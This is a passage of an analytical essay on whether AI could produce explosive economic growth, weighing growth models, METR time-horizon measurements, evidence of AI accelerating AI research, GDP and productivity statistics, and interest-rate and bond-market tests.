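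In October, Anthropic was preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at up to $2 trillion, so it gains if investors believe in very fast growth. But anyone can check the equations and change the inputs, and Acemoglu was among the economists who commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Korinek and colleagues also start from gains of 35 to 57 percent per task, although an analysis of conversations with Claude had suggested that it makes people about five times as productive. Anthropic's financial interest is more reason to be wary of which scenario it quotes than to doubt the arithmetic.

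### Epoch AI's GATE model

In the Anthropic model, the modellers choose how fast AI improves. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, instead derives the speed from investment. Spending on chips and research increases "effective compute," which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Each tenfold increase in the effective compute used to train an AI system automates the same additional share of tasks, until none are left. Compute not used for training runs digital workers, which produce output alongside people and ordinary capital. Part of that output pays for more chips and research.

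GATE calculates the investment that would give a typical household the best possible consumption over time, as if one well-informed planner ran the world economy. It does not simulate individual companies or markets. Tasks in the model are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so too little of one task limits the gains from doing more of the others.

With the model's default settings, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who worked on the model, call this "extremely unlikely" in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They put more weight on the general pattern, in which growth can exceed 20 percent once AI can do 30 percent of tasks and reaches 30 percent when AI can do 50 to 70 percent.

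Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers never find other work. Growth was still 12 percent once AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it was explosive near full automation. They conclude that weak links restrain growth less than they had expected. They also warn that adding obstacles until the results look normal may just force the model to give the answer the modeler wants.

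One of GATE's predictions has already failed. Its optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and more than a hundred times the actual amount. Potlogea and Ho take this gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but admit that investors may see something the model leaves out. The second explanation seems more likely, because the model's planner is by default certain that enough computing power will automate every task, and no investor can be certain of that. Even with two of the obstacles switched on, the model's optimal investment is 15 percent of world output.

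Several omissions lead GATE to overestimate growth. It assumes that software can replace people at physical tasks without robots, that training data never run short and that regulation protects no jobs. But it also holds technology outside AI constant, which leads it to underestimate growth. Epoch AI left out progress in other technology partly because it would often have produced hyperbolic growth, in which consumption becomes infinite, and the model's solution method can't handle that. As a result, the growth rate in GATE levels off after full automation, much as in the AK model.

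Epoch AI's announcement of its GATE model, *GATE* (2025), advises against treating the model's results as precise predictions. Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025* says GATE still needs to be calibrated with real-world data before it can produce realistic predictions.

### Which inputs drive the results

In three of these calculations, AI does or can do about 30 percent of all work, but the growth rates differ widely. Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI adds 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. Growth reaches 15 percent in the extreme Anthropic scenario and passes 20 percent in GATE.

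Growth is faster in the extreme scenario than in Aghion and Bunel's projection mainly because the gains arrive sooner. The scenario's TFP gain is only about twice as large. Extra capital then raises the GDP gain to 32 percent, nearly all of it within three years instead of ten. Spread evenly over a decade, the same 32 percent would lift growth from 2 percent to about 5 percent a year. Growth is faster still in GATE because firms use AI as soon as it can do a task, and the economy can keep adding digital workers beyond those needed to replace the people who did the work before.

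Adoption matters as much as capability. If AI were as capable as in the extreme scenario but people used it as little as in the modest one, the TFP gain would drop from 14 percent to about 5 percent. Korinek told Axios in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are rising.

None of these models estimates how likely its inputs are. Each scenario shows how high GDP will be if AI does a given amount of work by 2030 and the economy responds as the equations assume. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios, so the middle one isn't a best guess and the outer two don't mark the limits of what could happen. The survey doesn't provide those probabilities either. About 10 percent of its respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario, but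 that doesn't mean the scenario has a 10 percent chance of happening.

Readers who want an expected value have to assign their own probabilities to the scenarios. Someone who gave the modest scenario 50 percent, the substantial one 40 percent and the extreme one 10 percent would expect AI to raise GDP by about 7.4 percent by 2030. The extreme scenario would contribute 3.2 percentage points of that, so raising its probability to 20 percent and lowering the modest scenario's to 40 percent would increase the expected gain to more than 10 percent.

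## What measurements of AI progress show

The scenarios for 2030 assume a speed at which AI will improve. How fast it has improved so far is easier to establish, though no single measure captures it. On most broad measures, progress sped up around 2024. It is less clear whether progress is still speeding up, and the answer depends partly on the scale used.

### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measure is METR's 50 percent time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete.

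METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer, and the agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

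| Period | Doubling time of the horizon | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Reported in November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The first three rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's latest update. According to that report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At the start of the year, the longest measured horizon was about five hours.

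Growth was clearly faster after 2023 than before. But the newest doubling time, about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days for 2024 to 2025, so these figures don't show that the acceleration has continued. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. The record looks more like exponential growth that switched to a faster rate than like growth that keeps speeding up. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, though most of the fast growth came later.

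### Why the longest estimates are unreliable

Placing the 50 percent point requires enough tasks that a model fails, and there were too few of these for the best models. Most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The January version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

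Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

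The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the horizons would still double at the same pace. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. It could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

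The choice of tasks matters more. In January METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised others and switched to new testing software. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because two versions of GPT-4 scored lower than before and GPT-5 scored higher. METR attributes most of the changes in scores to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and only a small part to the software.

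The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025. Models therefore got through the easier range in the same years that growth seemed to speed up, which may explain part of the acceleration but can't explain the later rise from hours to days.

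### A test for a change of slope

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures: this index, METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning puzzles. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. It then added a data point and repeated the process.

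Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, which means progress jumped and then continued at a faster but steady rate. However, several curves that keep bending upwards fitted nearly as well, so the data don't show which shape is right.

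WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies have not trained for. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Companies use such checks to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The acceleration may therefore not extend to AI capabilities in general. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change of slope.

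### One record, several shapes

Epoch AI's mathematics index uses a formula in which a model's ability determines the log odds of answering a question correctly, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose ability rises steadily, so that the log odds on a certain question go up by 2 every year.

| Year | Log odds | Odds | Success rate | Attempts per failure |
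| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −4 | 0.018 | 1.8% | 1.02 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.14 | 12% | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 8.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 55 | 98% | 56 |

All four columns describe the same progress. The log odds rise in a straight line, and the odds grow exponentially. The success rate seems to take off around year 2 and then stall. The last column barely changes for two years and then rises sharply.

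Chess ratings have the same ambiguity. The Elo scale is logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Ord points out that people often describe progress in computer chess as merely linear, when they could equally call it exponential by citing the odds. This weakens David Thorstad's argument from chess, because the gains are linear only in Elo points and there is no reason to treat those as the natural unit.

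Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* extends the comparison with chess ratings to time horizons. The logarithm of a task's length works like the task's rating, and a model with the same rating completes the task half the time. A horizon that doubles every few months is therefore like a chess engine that gains the same number of points every few months.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more radically that AI capability has no scale like Celsius, on which each extra unit always means the same amount of change. Without such a scale, one cannot say that AI is accelerating. This is a strong objection to reading growth theory into a benchmark chart, since a suitable choice of scale can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line. It is weaker against Epoch AI's result, because three scales all showed a bend when reasoning models arrived, though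 nobody had designed them to. Some units also matter for their own sake, and for economic growth these are the speed of research and the value of what people produce.

### Infinite on one scale, finished on another

A change of scale can even create a singularity. Suppose a system fails at 10 percent of its tasks, and this figure falls by one percentage point a month. The system completes 10 tasks per failure at first, 20 after five months, 100 after nine and infinitely many after ten, when it stops failing. If A is the number of tasks per failure, then dA/dt = kA², which is the equation for hyperbolic growth with p = 2. Yet the failure rate falls at a constant pace, without any feedback loop.

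Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained one infinity at the centre and another at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing escapes. No change of coordinates removes the infinity at the centre, but physicists took decades to establish that the one at the event horizon came from Schwarzschild's choice of coordinates and vanishes in others.

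Time horizons behave somewhat like the average time between failures. As an illustration, suppose that an agent has the same small chance of a fatal error in every hour's worth of human work. If that chance is h, it completes a task of T hours with probability e^(−hT), and its 50 percent horizon is 0.69/h. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, and eliminating errors makes it infinite. (Real agents are less uniform. A constant error rate would put the 80 percent horizon at about a third of the 50 percent horizon, but GPT-5's was 26 minutes, less than a fifth.)

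An infinite horizon would therefore mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested. Ord notes that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn continuously from experience, and that other systems could solve harder problems with less computing power. The horizon also measures the length of tasks, not the speed of the AI's work, so a rise towards infinity would not by itself shorten the generation time of AI research. An AI that could reliably finish software projects of any length would still be extremely valuable, but a horizon chart curving towards a vertical line would be poor evidence that economic output will do the same.

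### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and require no knowledge of a particular workplace. Its November update added work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

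Windows on Theory suggests that messy work may impose a "messiness tax" that shortens a model's horizon by a fixed proportion. In an office, for example, a model might manage only a tenth of its measured horizon, but that tenth would still double every few months. If so, the tests exaggerate what AI can do today but not how fast it improves.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes this with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations based on METR's tests put the best models' 80 percent horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for real research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models, the gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply, so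 the gap seems to be widening.

The gap looks much smaller at a 50 percent success rate. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. Some real requests are also impossible to fulfil. If more than a fifth were, no model could reach 80 percent at any task length. Naam discusses this objection himself. His comparison is good evidence that a horizon of a week doesn't mean AI can take over a week of a researcher's work, but four months of data from one company are much weaker evidence about the trend.

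Capability on tests can far outpace automation. Windows on Theory considers the assumption that the share of jobs that take longer than a time T shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so that each doubling of the horizon halves the share of work AI can't do. Since GPT-4, the horizon has grown almost 700-fold, from 3.5 minutes to about 40 hours. If the assumption held, people would have almost no software work left. Yet OpenAI's agents still fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

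### Has AI sped up AI research?

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of how AI affects individual programmers' speed. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. In a later round, reported in February 2026, returning developers took about 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 percent less, but neither result clearly differed from zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers now refused to take part or held back tasks to avoid working without AI. The 2025 trial is old for this field, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

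Companies' internal figures are more recent and mostly measure activity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Researchers were also writing code faster and running more experiments.

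An agent-workday counts how long an agent runs, whether or not it achieves anything. Even if each agent-workday were as productive as a human workday, OpenAI's research labour would have grown only 4.1-fold. In the formula that gives labour an exponent of one third because experiments need chips, this increase raises research effort by a factor of 1.6. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many bottlenecks and people still choose priorities and judge results.

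A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), separates inputs, such as spending on agents relative to staff costs, from outputs. But its outputs include lines of code changed and the number of experiments, which can both rise without any discovery. Its capability index is a more relevant measure. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs, and that some researchers' agents used up to $23,000 worth of computing a day. Spending that much suggests that the company values the work, but it doesn't show what the work produced.

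The best evidence of faster progress comes from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's AI capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that there was a single jump, when the company introduced its Mythos model, rather than a lasting change of pace. The public models alone would leave that possibility open.

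Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The twofold figure also comes from a capability index, so it has the problems of scale that such indices have.

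Anthropic's safety policy counts an acceleration in AI progress as "dramatic" if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI, rather than more computing power, is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it might be about to meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, believes the company has already met it, and adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

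Most of the argument depends on that "if". A pace that has doubled once could double again, or it could stay at the new level, as the two straight lines in Epoch AI's analysis would suggest. The computing power used to train models was also growing quickly, doubling about every six months by an estimate that Windows on Theory cites. Both the compounding and the returns to research, r, depend on how much progress would have occurred with the same chips and fewer AI researchers, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

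### Revenue

AI companies' revenue measures something between capability and economic output, because customers pay only for what they find useful. Anthropic's annualised revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, rose from about $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in the spring of 2026. That is a 300-fold increase in three years, or 570 percent a year. The figure grew about ninefold during 2025, tripled in one quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by early May. OpenAI's revenue started from a higher base and grew by 200 to 300 percent in 2025.

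Anthropic's revenue grew super-exponentially for a while, but that can't last. At 570 percent growth a year, revenue of $30 billion would exceed the world's output of about $111 trillion in a little over four years. Growth must slow before then, but the calculation doesn't show how soon, or how large the company will be when it does.

The growth rate of fast-growing software companies typically falls by a third to a half each time their revenue doubles. If Anthropic's growth rate fell the same way from 570 percent, its revenue would reach roughly $500 billion to $1 trillion after three years, compared with $9 trillion if growth stayed constant. A leaked internal projection was lower, at about $150 billion in 2029. But Anthropic's growth had kept accelerating at a size where other software companies slow down, so their record may be a poor guide.

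Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what AI adds to output. It overstates the contribution by including money that AI companies pay to suppliers, whose production is already counted in GDP, and understates it when customers gain more than they pay. Falling prices make revenue hard to compare over time. According to Windows on Theory, the cost of a given level of AI capability falls at least tenfold a year, so the same revenue can pay for far more work a year later.

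AI revenue can grow very fast and still be small next to the world economy. A rise from $30 billion to between $500 billion and $1 trillion in three years would directly add only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to world growth, even if every dollar were new output. A much larger effect would have to come from what customers do with the AI they buy.

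## What economic statistics and market prices show

If AI is transforming the economy, ordinary statistics on output, productivity and income should eventually show it. Bond and share prices might show it sooner, because investors trade on what they expect to happen.

### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021) proposed six statistical signs of a coming takeoff. He defined an economic singularity as crossing a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI cascade through the economy and growth rises rapidly. Under this definition, growth is super-exponential, but output doesn't have to become infinite.

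In a 2017 draft, Nordhaus noted that the cost of computing fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. In his account, this speeds up growth in the whole economy only if information can easily replace other inputs or products (an elasticity of substitution above 1). He looked for such substitution in 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a shrinking share of spending, which suggests that consumers don't easily substitute one category for another.

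His overall conclusion was that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing when it should have been speeding up.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Transformation Tracker* keeps three of his six tests and adds others, such as electricity generation and interest rates.

| Nordhaus's test | In the tracker? | Result on 1 July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital can easily replace labour | No, timely estimates are hard to get | |
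| Productivity growth rises | Yes | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | No, the expected direction is unclear | |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Yes, as three indicators | One strong, two mild |
| More productivity growth goes unmeasured | Not yet, for lack of regular data | |

The fourth test is ambiguous because automation could push the ratio of capital to output either way. Firms may build many data centres before they produce much output, which raises the ratio. But if each machine later produces more, the ratio falls.

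### Comparing the present with simulated histories

For each indicator, the tracker fits a straight trend to data from about 1997 to 2019 and measures how far and for how long the indicator usually strays from it. It then simulates many possible paths after 2019 and checks where the latest one-year average falls among them. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as evidence against it.

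In the July update, two of the twelve indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The neutral ones included growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation."

Six of the twelve indicators gave positive results. If the indicators were independent and nothing had changed, chance alone would produce six or more only about 2 percent of the time. But they are not independent, since three of them concern software and computing equipment. The simulations also assume that each trend stopped in 2010. If an indicator stood at 35 percent in 2010 and kept rising by half a point a year, as it had before, it would reach 43 percent in 2026. The simulations would still centre on 35 percent, so the tracker could show strong evidence even though the trend had not changed.

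Stanford chose this method so that the persistence of an old trend would count as evidence. That is reasonable if the transformation began decades ago with computers, but it is a weak way to detect a recent change caused by AI. The two indicators with strong evidence, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, had both been rising since long before modern AI.

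### Why a rising capital share proves little

If machines did all the work, their owners would receive almost all income, so the capital share would be close to 100 percent. But the capital share could also rise without automation or any additional output, for example if greater market power or weaker unions let firms cut wages and keep the difference as profit.

The share of output that doesn't go to workers is also still less than half, far from 100 percent. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American workers received 52.7 percent of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026. This is the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. A stable share wouldn't rule out extensive automation either, because weak links can keep most income with workers while machines take over more tasks.

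Another of the tracker's indicators is closer to the AK model, in which machines build machines. It measures how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. A figure of 100 percent would mean that electronics production needed no human labour at any stage. The figure is flat or slightly falling. The highest figure for any industry is also flat, and below its peak from earlier this century. So the statistics show a larger share of income going to capital, but no movement towards machines that reproduce themselves without workers.

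### The newest figures

*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so output rose by about 1.1 percent in those three months. The annual rate had been 2.2 percent in the second quarter and 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites an estimate of 2.9 percent for the current quarter.

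Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose even faster than GDP.

| US nonfarm businesses | Labour productivity growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.9% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |

The 4.9 percent is the highest quarterly figure since 2020, but quarterly productivity figures are erratic. A month earlier, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported a preliminary estimate of 3.6 percent for the same quarter. Over the past year, productivity has grown only slightly faster than its average since 1947. Growth has recovered from the weak years after the 2008 financial crisis, and AI may have contributed to that. But the current period begins in late 2019, three years before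 ChatGPT, and none of these figures yet resembles double-digit growth.

Total factor productivity, which leaves out growth that comes from additional equipment, showed no break from recent levels in Stanford's July update.

### Data centres count before they are useful

GDP includes new buildings, equipment and software when firms produce or install them. A data centre therefore adds to GDP while it is under construction, even if nobody ever uses it. Any effect on productivity comes only when customers use AI to produce more.

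*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the first estimate for the third quarter, the fastest pace since 2020. Investment in computers and related equipment grew by 37.4 percent and in software by 9.6 percent. Part of this spending went on imports, which do not add to American output. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $6 billion of that goes on imported chips, only $4 billion is production in the United States. Rainey also reports that data centres crowded out home building, which fell.

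The best available figures for AI investment come from five companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles their capital spending from company filings and forecasts.

| Year | Capital spending by the five companies | Relative to US GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
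| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s. The comparison is approximate because the companies in the table also spend abroad and on things like warehouses, and the table leaves out smaller AI data-centre companies.

Investment adds to growth only when it increases. A rise from $381 billion to $755 billion adds at most about 1.2 percentage points to US growth in 2026, before subtracting imports and spending abroad. If investment then stayed at $755 billion, it would add nothing to growth the following year, and a return to $381 billion would subtract as much as the increase had added. AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2 percent growth in output over the year to the end of 2025, or roughly 0.4 percentage points.

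GDP is also a gross measure, so replacing worn-out equipment counts as output. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value every year. Owners of $1 trillion of equipment would then have to spend $250 billion a year to maintain its total value, and all of that spending would count towards GDP in the countries where the replacements were made.

### What GDP misses

AI could make people better off in ways that GDP does not record, most clearly through free services. GDP counts what people buy at its market price, so a free chatbot, however useful, adds little beyond any advertising revenue it earns its owner.

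Measured output can even fall when AI replaces a paid service. If someone writes a will with a $20 chatbot subscription instead of paying a lawyer $1,000, they have a will and $980 left over, but statisticians record less legal work and a small software purchase. GDP recovers once the customer spends the savings on something else and the lawyer finds other work. It would reflect the gain immediately only if statisticians treated the chatbot's will as the same product as the lawyer's, at a lower price.

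Collapsing prices also make GDP harder to interpret, because spending shifts away from services that become much cheaper, as in Baumol's cost disease. If the price of a service falls by 99 percent and people buy ten times as much of it, they spend only a tenth as much on it as before, and even very fast growth in that service then barely affects GDP. This small effect is partly justified, since more of a service that people already have in abundance may be worth little to them. But it is misleading if a new or free product brings large benefits that market prices don't reflect.

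The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's GDP-B project tries to measure the benefits people get from goods as well as what they spend on them. The lab hopes to use it to add an indicator of unmeasured growth. Until then, nobody can say with much confidence how large AI's unrecorded benefits are.

An explosion across the whole economy would probably show up in economic statistics. At 30 percent growth, output would multiply by 3.7 in five years, compared with 1.1 at 2 percent. Statisticians who reported 2 percent growth would, after five years, be missing 70 percent of output. Much of that would be houses, vehicles and machines, which are easy to count and take energy to make. In July, growth in total energy consumption was around its historical average, and electricity generation showed only a slight uptick. An explosion limited to free or very cheap digital services would be much easier to miss.

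### Why expecting a boom should raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and may even want to borrow against their future income. With less saving and more borrowing, real interest rates (what lenders earn after inflation) have to rise. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this link to test whether investors expect AI to transform the economy.

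The simplest version of the argument is

real interest rate = ρ + g/ε

where ρ is how impatient people are, g is expected growth in consumption per person, and ε measures how willing they are to move consumption from one date to another. If ρ is 1 percent and ε is 1, growth of 1 percent implies a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. Economists disagree about ε. With the same growth of 30 percent, the rate would be 16 percent if ε were 2 and 61 percent if it were 0.5.

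Expecting human extinction would also raise real interest rates, because people have no reason to save for a future they won't live to see. High real rates therefore can't show whether investors expect a boom or a catastrophe, but low rates should be evidence that they don't confidently expect either.

Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, which pay a real rate directly, to test the link between growth and interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher long-term real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They also used forecasters' expectations for up to 89 countries and found that, on average, real rates rose by about half a percentage point when expected growth rose by one point.

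Expected growth and real interest rates are only loosely related. Expected growth explained about a quarter of the differences in real rates in the data on inflation-linked bonds, and only 1 percent in the larger set of countries. These data also don't include any economy that expected growth of 30 percent. Chow and colleagues reply that the effect of such a large shock should outweigh everything else that affects rates. If real rates rose by only half a percentage point for each point of growth, an increase in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent would raise them by 14 points.

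### How much do today's rates rule out?

In an earlier online post, Chow and colleagues argued that low 30- to 50-year real interest rates meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within that time or that markets were badly underestimating it. Rates are no longer especially low. The US government's 30-year inflation-linked bonds paid 2.7 percent above inflation in May 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter, and Stanford's tracker lists the 10-year real rate as mild evidence of transformation.

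A real interest rate of 2.7 percent is far too low if investors are sure that growth will explode, but the test is much weaker if they only think it possible. Suppose ε is 1 and investors expect growth of 2 percent a year for the next 30 years, with some chance of a decade at 30 percent.

| Chance of the explosive decade | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 2 points |
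| 100% | More than 8 points |

A bond is worth most to people in futures where they are not rich, so those futures influence its price most. Even a 50 percent chance of explosive growth raises interest rates only about a quarter as much as certainty would. The effect of a 10 percent chance would be too small to distinguish from the bond market's ordinary movements.

Rates can also be high for other reasons. Inflation reached 3.8 percent in October 2026, and Brown notes that strong growth could give the Federal Reserve more room to raise interest rates. Companies borrowing to build data centres compete for savings, which can raise rates even if the data centres turn out to be a mistake. An earlier theoretical paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), adds that households might compete to own assets before a breakthrough to secure a larger share of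 later income. In its model, this competition raises rates well before the technology arrives.

Other theories predict that interest rates could fall. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca, 2026) models a jump in growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate drops to almost zero. Households differ in this model, so if the owners of risky assets receive most of the gains, the people who buy safe bonds may have no reason to expect to be richer. Chow and colleagues also acknowledge exceptions, because uncertainty about the future makes people save more and desirable new products could keep additional money valuable even to the rich.

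### What happened when new models came out

The bond market's reaction to new AI models is a more direct test. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates and stayed lower for about six weeks. For some bonds, the average fall was more than a tenth of a percentage point. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

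The simple saving argument predicts the opposite for good news about AI. Taken literally, a standard model implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.05 points a year, or made an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) slightly less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss other explanations. The gains might go to wealthy people who save most of their income, or AI might make government debt safer by improving public finances.

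The result is fragile. With thirty releases in 38 months, the periods around them overlap heavily. After correction for the number of tests, the declines are statistically significant within 15 trading days of a release but not within 30. An earlier version of the paper implied that releases in 2023 and 2024 had together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, a large drop for a market with an average yield of about 4.25 percent. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reproduced the decline but found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. With both open and closed models included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Bond traders may well be paying attention to AI, but their reactions don't reveal what growth they expect.

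Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth could raise future profits, but it would also raise the interest rate that investors use to discount them, so average share prices could rise or fall. The company that profits most might not yet be on the stock market, or a government might take most of the profits.

### Working backwards from investment

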